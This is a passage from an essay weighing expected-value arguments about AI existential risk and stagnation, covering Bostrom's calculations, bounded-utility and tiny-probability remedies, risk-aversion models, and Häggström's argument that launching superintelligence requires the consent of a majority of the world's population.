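Other critics accept that a larger flourishing population would be better, but distrust calculations that multiply an enormous number by a tiny probability. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls his unease about Bostrom's claim, in a 2013 paper, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This follows if the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, since a millionth of one percent of that is a hundred million. Häggström did not dispute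 the arithmetic, but he feared that politicians might take the claim literally.

The same worry applies to the argument for faster AI research. Suppose a grant to AI researchers reduces the chance of permanent stagnation by one in a billion. With 8 × 10²³ years of life at stake, the grant is worth 8 × 10¹⁴ years of life, as many as everyone in the stagnant civilisation would live over its entire 100,000-year history. Nobody could ever check whether the grant had this effect or instead increased the danger by one in a billion, which would do equally vast harm.

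One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some level, such as one in a million. This undermines the case for the grant, but stagnation can still count as a catastrophe, because proponents think a great future is reasonably likely if humanity builds AI safely. Ignoring tiny probabilities therefore weakens claims about what one donor or researcher can achieve much more than it weakens the claim that a permanent halt would be terrible. Governments and leading companies can't use this remedy to dismiss their own influence, because they might change the probabilities by whole percentage points.

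Another remedy is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be. In Jones's model, wellbeing can rise without limit if *γ* is 1 or less, and any risk short of certain extinction is then worth taking for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. With a limit, the loss from stagnation is the gap between today's level and the limit. Almost nothing would change if the best possible future were worth a million times as much as the stagnant one. If it were worth only twice as much, stagnation would lose half of what was possible, and the threshold for building soon in the first example would be 13% instead of 6.25%.

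### Gambling with other people's lives

All these calculations rank gambles by their expected results. Some people object that nobody has the right to make such a gamble on everyone else's behalf. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

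The taxi example shows that a 1% risk of death is a lot, but it does not show how much consent matters. For someone with 40 years to live, a 1% chance of death shortens expected life by about five months, so accepting it to save five minutes would be foolish even if everybody agreed. On Bostrom's assumptions, accepting the same risk would add more than a thousand years. His surgery comparison leaves out the problem of consent, because a patient normally chooses whether to have the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence makes that choice for everyone and risks all their lives.

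Häggström asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a total prohibition. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that the outcome would probably depend on processes that were neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question was how different people might nudge it. That may be a realistic forecast, but it does not address the objection that the process itself is unjust.

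The models give some reason to worry about who decides. Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. In their model, lowering risk aversion (*γ*) from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable chance of extinction from 0.28% to 45%, so a modest difference between decision-makers could change the decision.

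A vote would not necessarily stop AI, though. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, and Jones finds that people with low incomes should be more willing to gamble. Refusing to build AI would also harm people who never agreed to it, such as patients who will die of diseases it might have cured. Someone who puts great weight on consent can reply that imposing a new danger is worse than failing to remove an old one. Bostrom drew a similar distinction when he suggested that killing people at random differs from allowing technology to advance, but people who build and launch a dangerous AI are doing more than allowing technology to advance.

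Requiring consent limits what people may do to reach a good outcome, but doesn't determine how good each outcome is. Someone can therefore believe that permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe and still deny that a company may risk everybody's life to prevent it. The same principle counts against a permanent ban, which would bind later generations who had no say in it. A pause that those generations could end would leave the decision to them.
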